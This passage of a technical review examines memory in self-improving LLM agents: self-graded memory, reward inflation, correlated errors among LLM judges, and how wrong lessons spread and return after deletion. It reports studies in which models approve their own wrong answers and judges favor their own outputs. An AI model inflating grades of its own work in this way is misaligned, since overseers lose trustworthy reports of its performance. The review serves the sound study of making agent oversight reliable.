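| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
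| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Both rewordings helped on average, but neither helped every model. Mistral Large 4 improved very little with the single instruction and did slightly worse with the added note. The single instruction had the larger average effect, but it introduced both neutral wording and the option to change nothing, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

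The lessons suggest how the error can happen. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but in the next run Qwen cited it and started with the worse tool before anything had failed. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 instead described the failure as "expected variance" and recommended staying with the better tool. Two other misleading lessons followed the same pattern as Qwen's, but Nakayashiki did not measure how common the pattern was.

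Planting a bad instruction in a model's memory does not reliably show whether the model will be misled by lessons it draws from bad luck. Kimi K3 never followed a planted note that told it to use the worse tool without giving a reason, but its own lessons from bad luck misled it in 12.5% of cases. Models may be more likely to follow a lesson with a plausible explanation than a bare command.

The experiment covers only one step of learning. Each model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it, so the results don't show what happens when lessons accumulate or how often real agents face such choices. If the tools' success rates differ by 25 points, an 11-point increase in wrong choices lowers the next run's expected success rate by only about 3 points. Real agents might do worse, because few have a complete and reliable log to check a lesson against. Each model also read only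 its own lessons, so we can't tell whether the weaker models wrote worse advice or applied it less carefully. No model read a second report of the failure without advice, so some of the effect may have come from seeing the failure mentioned twice.

The experiment was also an easy test of the rewordings, because every failure in it was temporary. In real use, a failure sometimes means that a tool has broken or a website has changed. Nakayashiki did not test whether an agent with the reworded instructions would learn from such a failure, or would dismiss it as bad luck and keep doing what no longer works.

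## Memory graded by the agent itself

A wrong grade does more harm when the agent stores it in memory than when it uses it only once. If the agent wrongly approves an answer and stops working, it fails only that task. But it uses the grades in its memory bank to decide which past attempts to copy and which to avoid. It may copy a wrong attempt, approve the result and store it with another high grade.

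*Memento* (2025) describes an agent for research tasks that stores each past case as a task, a plan and a reward showing whether the plan worked. Before planning a new task, the agent reads a few stored cases, selected by similarity or by a learned estimate of their usefulness. The rewards come from the environment. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the agent grades itself because the environment provides no reward.

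Self-graded memory can work. ReasoningBank improved its agent even though its judge was often wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that self-grading is riskiest on tasks where a wrong attempt can look right.

### How often models approve their own mistakes

Self-grade bias is the grade an agent gives its own attempt minus the correct grade. If 1 means right and 0 means wrong, the bias is +1 when the agent approves a wrong attempt, −1 when it rejects a right one, and 0 otherwise.

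Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%), GPT-5.4-mini approved 54% (49% to 58%) and GPT-5.4 approved 41% (36% to 47%).

The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the procedure for establishing ground truth differed between them. Each model also graded a different set of mistakes. A model that gets the easy questions right makes mistakes only on hard ones, and those may be more difficult to recognize.

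Correcting the grades requires further evidence about each memory. If a right answer and a wrong one both received a 1, any formula that uses only the stored grade, such as lowering every grade by the same amount, will still give them equal grades.

An inflated grade can affect later tasks in two ways. Some agents retrieve highly graded memories more often, for example by sampling each memory with a weight of *e*^(grade/*T*), where a lower *T* favors high grades more strongly. With *T* = 0.5, raising a wrong memory's grade from 0 to 1 multiplies its weight by about 7.4. Other agents retrieve by similarity alone but still see the grade, and may copy a highly graded memory more readily.

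The first effect appeared in the factual memories, where the agent reused the most overvalued mistakes more often when it ranked memories by grade. Ranking by grade would produce this pattern almost automatically, so the finding does not measure how much the agent's later work suffers.

### A model of the feedback

Asadolahi and colleagues use a simple model to estimate that harm. Call a memory trusted if its stored grade marks it as a success, and let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent fails a share *e* of its new tasks, and this share rises with *p*:

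*e* = *e*₀ + *kp*

Here *e*₀ is the failure rate when every trusted memory is right, and *k* measures how strongly wrong memories affect the agent. If the grader accepts a share *a* of wrong attempts and a share *s* of right ones, the wrong share of the new trusted memories is, as in the earlier formula for accepted attempts,

*ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)*s*]

The bank settles when this share equals *p*, because new memories then have the same mix as the old ones. Setting the two equal, replacing *e* with *e*₀ + *kp* and collecting terms gives

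*k*(*s* − *a*)*p*² − [*s* − *e*₀(*s* − *a*) − *ka*]*p* + *e*₀*a* = 0

Take the agent from the first worked example, which fails 40% of its tasks and has a grader that accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. With *k* = 0.38, the equation becomes

0.19*p*² − 0.548*p* + 0.16 = 0

One of the two solutions is above 1, which is impossible for a share. The share of wrong entries in memory therefore settles at the other, about 33%, compared with 23% if memory had no effect on the agent's failures.

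The share of wrong memories rises by less with each batch. In the first batch of trusted memories, 23% are wrong. Reading them raises the agent's failure rate from 40% to 49%, so 30% of the next batch are wrong, then 32% and 33% of the following two. By then the agent fails about 53% of its tasks.

With these numbers, the memory bank can't stay entirely wrong. If every trusted memory were wrong, the agent would still succeed on 22% of its tasks and the grader would reject most of its failures, so only 61% of the next batch of memories would be wrong.

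The value of *k*, 0.38, is the slope of a straight line fitted to data from an agent that writes database queries. The agent's failure rate was 32% when none of its retrieved memories were wrong but trusted, and 61% when all of them were. Its self-grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, close to the observed 42%. Without the feedback from wrong memories to new failures, it predicts 28%.

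The match is weak evidence for Asadolahi and colleagues' claim that errors compound through memory, because they estimated all the model's inputs from the same run that supplied the observed 42%. The prediction of 28% also assumes that the agent would fail 32% of the time without feedback, but the same agent failed 47.6% of the time when it had no memory. If the same grader had scored that agent's attempts, about 43% of the accepted ones would have been wrong. The bank was therefore no worse than one that a grader this lenient would produce without feedback.

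The slope may partly reflect question difficulty. Easy questions tend to resemble other easy questions, so an agent facing one will often retrieve correct memories but succeed because the question is easy. The slope remained between 0.32 and 0.40 within each of three difficulty levels, which counts against this explanation, but questions also vary in difficulty within a level. When the researchers recalculated the slope as if the agent had retrieved eight memories, it rose to 0.44, although the agent had read only four of them. The unread memories cannot have misled the agent, so the true effect of wrong memories is probably smaller than 0.38, and the 33% in the example is more an illustration than a forecast.

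An average error rate for the whole memory bank can also hide large differences between topics. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models answered one question 150 times from a store of records. Each time, the model read eight randomly chosen records, and a program added its answer to the store without grading it or deleting anything. Of the 220 stores that began with nine false records out of ten, 173 ended up mostly false, 39 mostly true, and only 8 in between. A memory bank that is one-third wrong might likewise be almost entirely right on some topics and almost entirely wrong on others.

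### What a second grader has to add

One remedy is to have a second grader review the stored memories. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this helps only if the second grader's verdicts track ground truth and its errors don't follow the first grader's bias. They call these two conditions the error-independence assumption.

Let *b* be the self-grade bias of a memory and *v* the second grader's error on it. A correction moves the stored grade some fraction α of the way toward the second grader's verdict, so the new bias is (1 − α)*b* + α*v*. Now split *v* into a part that follows the first grader's bias and a part *u* that is unrelated to it, so that *v* = β*b* + *u*. The new bias is then

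[1 − α(1 − β)]*b* + α*u*

If the second grader is perfect, β and *u* are both zero, and choosing α = 1 removes the bias. If β = 1, the multiplier on *b* is 1 whatever the size of the correction, so the old bias stays and the second grader adds its own errors.

For values in between, let *B* be the variance of *b* and *N* the variance of *u*. The best choice of α removes this share of the variance in the bias:

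(1 − β)²*B* / [(1 − β)²*B* + *N*]

If *B* and *N* are equal, the correction removes 50% of the variance when β is 0, 20% when β is 0.5, and 1% when β is 0.9.

Asadolahi and colleagues describe independent errors as a necessary condition, but their proof rules out an improvement only when β is 1 or higher. When β is lower, a small enough correction still reduces the variance, so experiments are needed to determine whether a partly dependent judge is worth using.

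Their correlation measure is also awkward to compare between memory banks. With the error rates in the worked example, two graders' errors would correlate at 0.29 even if neither grader's mistakes influenced the other's, because both can err only by overrating wrong attempts or underrating right ones. The effect is small when nearly all attempts are wrong, as in the main experiment, but it means no single cutoff suits every bank.

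### Stronger judges and retrieved evidence

The main experiment tested several graders as a second check on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The stored grades initially had a correlation of 0.22 with ground truth. Each added grader could lower the grades of suspicious memories but could not change the answers. A perfect grader would have raised the correlation to 0.97.

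| Second grader | Correlation of its verdicts with truth | Correlation of its errors with self-grade bias | Correlation of stored grades with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, comparing repeated answers | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
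| Average of the three GPT-5.4 judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Grader using retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Among judges without retrieved evidence, the strongest, GPT-5.4, helped only slightly, and the weakest made the memory bank worse. Retrieved evidence raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.81. Before the correction, the agent trusted 144 answers, only 15 of them right. The grader with retrieved evidence withdrew trust from 123 wrong answers, leaving 21 trusted answers that included all 15 right ones. Withdrawing trust from 123 answers at random removed about 13 of the 15 right ones.

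This is strong evidence that checking facts against documents helps. It is weaker evidence that independent errors caused the improvement, because the grader with retrieved evidence was also by far the most accurate. Comparing repeated answers from the same model produced errors almost unrelated to the original bias, yet it barely improved the memory bank.

The questions were also unusually hard for the agent. The reported correlations imply that it answered about 16 of the 300 correctly and approved about 45% of its wrong answers. That approval rate is well above the 31% reported for the same model, so the two figures probably come from different sets of answers. A bank in which 95% of answers are wrong is very hard for any judge that must rely on what it remembers. Factual questions also suit retrieval, because someone has usually published the answer.

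### Why panels of judges added little

Averaging several judges reduces errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. In the same experiment, the errors of the two strongest GPT-5.4 judges correlated at 0.69. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to find the best weighting of all three judges, the combined verdicts correlated with truth at only 0.42. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. If this figure refers to answers that all three approved, their agreement was still somewhat informative, since only about 5% of the answers in the bank were right.

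All three judges came from one company, but using different companies' models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *c*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

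*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]

With nine judges and *c* = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/*c*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second dataset of the same kind, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. However, Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best member, and a developer without them would not know which judge to pick. The datasets also included many items on which people disagreed. Still, when all nine judges gave the same verdict on the first dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time.

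More accurate judges may share even more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, since accurate judges all appear wrong where the key is wrong.

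Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but did not always make it more accurate, because independent errors are of limited use if a judge makes too many of them. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

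One reason for the shared errors is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the agent is likely to approve it. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

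The problem extends beyond LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges made some of the same errors as decision models, another type of automatic grader, even when it compared more advanced versions of each.

Agreement with other memories can mislead in the same way. When Chen and colleagues added a new answer to memory only if it matched the majority of existing records, memory stores that were already mostly false became about 99% false. The rule rejected correct answers because they conflicted with the earlier mistakes.

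### Correcting an agent that writes database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested whether better grades improve an agent's later work. They used the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions by writing SQL database queries. A program counts a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query.

For each question, the agent read the four most similar past attempts and their grades, planned a query, wrote it, graded it and stored the attempt. The same model did the planning, writing and grading, without access to the reference query.

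The corrected version, called LUCID, used three checks that don't require knowing the correct answer. The first looked for queries that crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. The second looked for queries that returned nothing when the question called for an answer. The third looked for queries that filtered on a name or phrase absent from the question, which the agent might have copied from an unrelated memory. LUCID changed the grade of a suspicious attempt from 1 to 0 and left all other grades unchanged.

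Such checks miss many wrong queries, but they can still help if most of the attempts they flag are wrong. Let *g* be the average benefit of withdrawing trust from a wrong memory, *h* the average harm of withdrawing it from a right one, and *f* the share of flagged memories that are wrong. Withdrawing trust from flagged memories helps if *fg* is greater than (1 − *f*)*h*, or equivalently if *f* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). If the benefit and harm are equal, more than half the flags must be right, and in practice about 90% were.

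The percentages of correct queries were:

| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

Agents scored 1.6 points higher with self-graded memory than with no memory, even though some of the grades were wrong. Correcting the grades added another 2.9 points, or about 45 questions. The two memory agents differed only in their stored grades, so this comparison is better evidence that inflated grades do harm than the feedback model is.

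The size of the harm remains uncertain. The correction added 1.9 points in one task order (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6), and only these two orders were tested. No tested agent read past attempts without grades, so it is unclear whether the original self-grades were better than none.

BIRD's reference answers are another weakness. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), database experts reviewed 498 of its development questions and found errors in 52.8% of them, including wrong reference queries and ambiguous questions. Correcting 100 development questions raised one agent's score from 62% to 81%. The self-grader accepted 76% of the queries marked wrong, but some of those it accepted may therefore have been right.

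The faulty reference answers matter less when comparing the two memory agents, because both answered the same questions. They could still distort the comparison if the correction changed how often the agent reproduced the benchmark's mistakes.

### When a stronger judge is enough

A sufficiently accurate judge can clean up a memory bank even if it shares all its remaining errors with the agent. Return to the worked example and suppose that a memory stays trusted only if both graders accept it. An equally accurate second grader also accepts 90% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. A stronger one accepts 95% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. The feedback model then gives these results, assuming that the two graders' false rejections are unrelated:

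| Second grader | Share of the first grader's accepted errors that it also accepts | Wrong share of trusted memories without feedback | Wrong share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | 33% |
| Equally accurate, with partly shared errors | 60% | 16% | 22% |
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 40% | 12% | 14% |
| Stronger, with every accepted error shared | 12.5% | 4% | 4% |

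The stronger judge does best even though the agent had already accepted every wrong attempt that the judge accepts. A second grader's usefulness depends on how many of the wrong attempts the agent accepted it rejects. It can reject them because it makes different mistakes from the agent or because it makes few mistakes.

Such a judge is more likely to exist where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine benchmarks. They calculated the gain from using a judge as the success rate among solutions it accepted minus the solver's ordinary success rate. In the worked example, this gain would be 77% minus 60%, or 17 points.

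Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A judge can check a Sudoku solution from its rows, columns and boxes, but checking an obscure fact usually requires knowing it. GPT-5.4's poor results in the factual memory experiment therefore do not show that a stronger judge would fail at checking a proof or a calculation.

Lu and colleagues also found that models gained least when they judged their own solutions and most when a model from another family judged them. Judges accepted more wrong solutions when those solutions resembled their own. Post-training for reasoning (further training that improves problem-solving) made the Qwen models better at judging other families' solutions but more likely to approve their own mistakes, possibly because they already check their work while solving a problem, so the remaining errors are ones they missed the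 first time. The tested models had at most 72 billion parameters, and current leading models may behave differently.

As an agent improves, a judge that used to be good enough may miss more of its mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in its own answers, but favoritism toward its own work may not fully explain this. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to find.

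A judge's accuracy on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were 92% accurate on general responses but only 71% accurate on the safety dataset. If a judge lacks the necessary facts, a search tool may help more than a larger model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes letting a judge search the web when it is uncertain and withhold a verdict if it is still uncertain. This would not catch mistakes the judge makes confidently, which are the ones it is most likely to share with the agent.

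A developer can measure how many accepted errors a second grader catches by auditing some trusted memories. In the worked example without feedback, 100 trusted memories would contain about 23 wrong ones, and the developer could count how many of those the second grader also accepts. With so few errors, the estimated share could be off by about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a grader that repeats 60% of the agent's accepted errors from one that repeats 10%, but not from one that repeats 45%.

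## How a wrong lesson spreads and persists in memory

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent changing a flight reservation under rules that prohibit paying for the change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to use one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores a lesson to reorder them and try again. The attempt was correctly judged a failure, and bad luck didn't cause it, but following the lesson would still mean attempting the prohibited payment again.

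Three processes can spread an error or keep it in memory. In propagation, an agent retrieves a past attempt or lesson and copies the error in it. In rationalization, a model explains its own error in a way that justifies the wrong action. In reproduction, someone deletes a faulty lesson, but attempts guided by it remain in memory, and a model that summarizes them writes the same advice again.

### Copying past attempts

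Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how errors spread through memory in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks from network traffic. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples and, before each task, read one to four that were similar to it. The agents stored whole attempts rather than written lessons.

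The experiment compared four rules for adding new attempts. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Rule for adding attempts | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add what matches ground truth | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every experience did worse than agents that stored none, though only barely on network attacks. With medical records, it helped a great deal to filter experiences roughly, using only the agent's own signal that it had finished. On driving, an agent that stored the experiences an LLM judge approved did worse than it did with its original examples alone.

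Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a retrieved output when the new task closely resembles the retrieved one. For the medical-records tasks, where the agent's outputs are programs, they used embeddings to compare tasks and a plagiarism detector to compare programs. As the memory grew, the agent found closer matches and its programs became more like the stored ones. They show this in plots of running averages but don't report a coefficient for the strength of the relationship. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so some of the resemblance would appear even if the agent copied nothing.

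A second test on driving gives better evidence. The agent retrieved the same examples, but the researchers replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and the agent immediately did better. Its advantage over the ordinary agent grew with time when the memory accepted every attempt or used the judge to decide which to accept. We would expect this if copied errors return to memory and mislead later attempts. When the memory accepted only accurate attempts, the advantage disappeared after about 2,000 tasks.

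Deleting old attempts can limit the damage. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tested removes attempts the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another removes an attempt if

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₘ) / *m* ≤ β

where *m* is the number of tasks for which the agent read the attempt, each *u* is the score on one of those tasks, and β is a threshold. The rule takes effect after about five uses, so an attempt that led the airline agent into five refused payments would soon disappear.

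With correct scores, this second rule raised success by 3.8 points on medical records, 0.9 on driving and 4.3 on network attacks. With scores from a language model, it raised success by 0.7 points on medical records but lowered it by 3.0 on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, because the model's scoring mistakes caused the rule to delete useful attempts. Removing rarely used attempts was safer. When correct scores were used to add attempts, this method shrank the memories by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points.

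### Following written advice

The airline agent's memory contains advice, and agents may follow advice less closely than they copy past attempts. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the memories of four systems to see whether the agents' results changed. Scrambling past attempts or swapping in irrelevant ones usually made results considerably worse, but corrupting written lessons usually made little difference. In ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect.

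This suggests that many wrong lessons are harmless because the agent ignores them. But an average over a whole benchmark can hide the few cases where a lesson applies directly to the task. Zhu and colleagues looked for those cases. They chose customer-service tasks for which the agent's normal search had retrieved a lesson that human annotators had confirmed to be wrong, then ran the tasks with that lesson unchanged, removed or corrected:

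| Lesson in memory | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Everything else in the memory stayed the same, so this is causal evidence that a wrong lesson can spread its error. The agent made the error in 50% of runs with the lesson and 30% without it, so the lesson accounts for about 20 points. With 60 runs per condition, the margin of error for that difference would be about 17 points if the runs were independent. Some runs may have repeated the same task, which would widen the margin.

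A smaller experiment found less harm. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave an agent useful or deliberately wrong instructions for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It succeeded on 40% with the useful instructions, 23% with none and 20% with the wrong ones. Compared with having no instructions, it completed about one fewer task with the wrong ones and five more with the useful ones.

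### When the model that erred explains the error

Zhu and colleagues call a stored lesson a self-confirmation trap if it recommends or justifies an error the agent made in the attempt the lesson came from. The task's rules or the environment's feedback must show that it was an error. The term doesn't cover a note that accurately records the refused payment, or a mistake that a model introduces while summarizing a correct attempt, although such a mistake may do just as much harm.

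Their remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), separates the model that writes the lesson from the models that acted:

1. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model reads all four attempts along with the task, the rules and the feedback from the tools. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules ahead of accuracy and efficiency, and compares it with the others. It then writes one to three lessons that state when they apply.
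3. The two models that acted review each lesson separately. The system stores a lesson only if both approve it.

Suppose one of the four attempts at the reservation change uses a gift card and succeeds. The third model can then infer that the payment method explains the different outcome. An agent with only its own refused payment as evidence could more easily mistakenly attribute the failure to the order of the steps.

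Three annotators judged the lessons stored from retail customer-service tasks where at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They classed as traps 22% of the lessons from an agent explaining its own single attempt, 16% of those from ReasoningBank, 11% of those from ReasoningBank's extension that compares several attempts, and 5% of those from EDV. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many lessons were judged, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

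Of the proposed lessons, 80% were correct. Both reviewers approved 68% of the proposals, and 96.5% of those were correct, but the review also discarded 18% of the correct lessons. The reviewers' mistakes overlapped surprisingly little. One approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons, and the actual figure was 12%. The judges of factual answers described earlier shared far more of their errors. These reviewers may have shared fewer because they could check each lesson against written rules and four complete attempts.

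EDV also improved agents' later performance on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. On tasks the agents had not practiced, the average success rate was 85.1% with EDV, 81.1% with the ReasoningBank extension and 76.4% without memory. Lessons drawn from an agent's explanation of its own single attempt barely helped, giving a rate of 76.5%.

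The review accounts for only part of this improvement. On retail tasks that the agents had practiced, EDV scored 88.6% with the review and 87.1% without it. When one model filled every role, the score was 86.6% to 87.1%, depending on the model. Adding a two-model review to the ReasoningBank extension raised its score only from 86.0% to 86.4%.

EDV can still store a wrong lesson, because the reviewing models never rerun the task to test the advice, and all four attempts may contain the same error. The reviewers' instructions also put lessons from earlier tasks in the same section as the official rules. If the advice to retry a certificate payment were already in memory, a reviewer could treat it as policy and approve more advice like it.

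### Deleted lessons that come back

A developer who finds the airline lesson can delete it, but by then other parts of the memory may contain the same advice. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems after a source item was deleted, corrected, or made outdated by a tool change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. Their method withdraws everything derived from the source before rebuilding any of it, which brings that share to zero by design. The method needs a complete record of which items came from which, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, notes that lossy summaries destroy this record.

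Reproduction is harder to prevent because the lesson can return even after every copy has been deleted. While the lesson was in memory, agents may have tried the certificate payment several times with the steps in different orders. The record of those attempts is accurate, and it remains after the lesson is gone. A model that later looks for a pattern in that record may conclude that the agents had not yet found the right order, and write the same lesson again.

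Wang and colleagues break one round of this loop into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the attempts being summarized include one made with a faulty rule in view. Let α be the chance that the new rule is faulty when they do, and η the chance that the system then stores it. The chance of storing a faulty rule in this way is

*q* × α × η

With *q* = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the probability is 12% for each new rule. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it isn't evidence that the loop occurs, but it does show where the loop could be interrupted. *q* is zero if a system never summarizes attempts made under suspect rules, and η is zero if it rejects every faulty rule. A high α doesn't prove that the old rule caused the new error, because a difficult task might produce bad rules with or without the old one.

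The only direct evidence that wrong lessons produce new wrong lessons is an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they came from attempts that had involved a flagged rule, with a largest gap of 55 percentage points.

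The flags are a poor measure of whether a rule is wrong. Three retrievals were enough to classify a rule. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, it will succeed on at most one of three tasks half the time, so a rule with no effect has an even chance of being flagged at that point. Old and new rules about the same difficult tasks could also both be flagged without either influencing the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal, and they don't report how many rules it included.

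Other experiments establish causes for related parts of the process. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one false statement into conversations between simulated users and a model with 7 billion parameters. They let the statement enter through the model's memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Asking directly about an error could often bring it out even after it had stopped appearing in ordinary answers. A few turns after the insertion, repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, and repairing both the memory and the conversation removed 98.3%. The conversation had preserved part of the error, much as stored attempts might after a developer deletes a rule. However, the experiment used conversations about personal facts and plans, not agents completing tasks.

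*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rewriting can create errors even when every source is correct. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in a set without memory. After repeatedly updating its written lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles, it solved only about 54%. When it summarized all the solutions together instead of one after another, it still solved every puzzle. Performance also eventually fell when newer models managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. The old lessons were visible during each rewrite, so errors could carry over directly from them, without passing through new attempts.

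To test whether a faulty rule in memory causes agents to learn the same rule again, researchers could have agents attempt the same tasks with and without a known faulty rule, then delete the rule and have a model summarize each set of attempts separately. If the faulty advice reappeared more often in the summaries of attempts made with the rule, the rule would be the cause. None of these experiments made that comparison.

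### Storing attempts and discarding advice

Anti-Persistence, the method proposed by Wang and colleagues, never stores written advice. It keeps past attempts and their outcomes, together with a log of how the agent used them. For each new task, it proceeds as follows:

1. A program finds up to ten similar past tasks in the log and uses their results to choose one of four modes. The agent can read past attempts directly, or a model can write guidance about actions that worked, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid.
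2. The program retrieves up to five past attempts that suit the mode. For guidance about mistakes, it retrieves failures and adds one success for contrast if it has one.
3. Unless the agent is to read the attempts directly, a model writes guidance for this particular task.
4. The agent does the task. The program stores the attempt and its outcome, then discards the guidance.

The program usually picks the mode with the highest value of

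average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of similar tasks it found and *n* is how many of them used that mode. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and a success that required written guidance counts for 0.05 less. The second term is a bonus that gives rarely used modes another chance. With ten similar tasks, the bonus is 0.54 for a mode used twice and 0.38 for one used four times.

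Three models each made 500 practice attempts on each of three benchmarks, drawing repeatedly on a pool of 150 to 200 tasks, with separate tasks for testing. The benchmarks were household tasks in a text game, purchases in a simulated online shop and elementary-science tasks in ScienceWorld, another text game. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Attempts only | Rules only | Attempts and rules | Anti-Persistence |
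|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
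| Gemma-4-31B, household | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for attempts alone and about 49% for either memory that stored rules. It used about as many model calls per task as the others. The combined memory scored 2.2 points higher with Gemma on ScienceWorld, but Anti-Persistence's results there varied so much between runs that the difference means little. Reflexion, the older method of retrying with notes, also beat Anti-Persistence with Gemma on the household tasks, by 98.0% to 97.3%.

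The largest gap may come from Llama stopping too early and have little to do with wrong rules. With the combined memory, Llama averaged only 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, compared with 3.56 under Anti-Persistence. However, it scored 18.9% with the rules-only memory while making almost as few calls.

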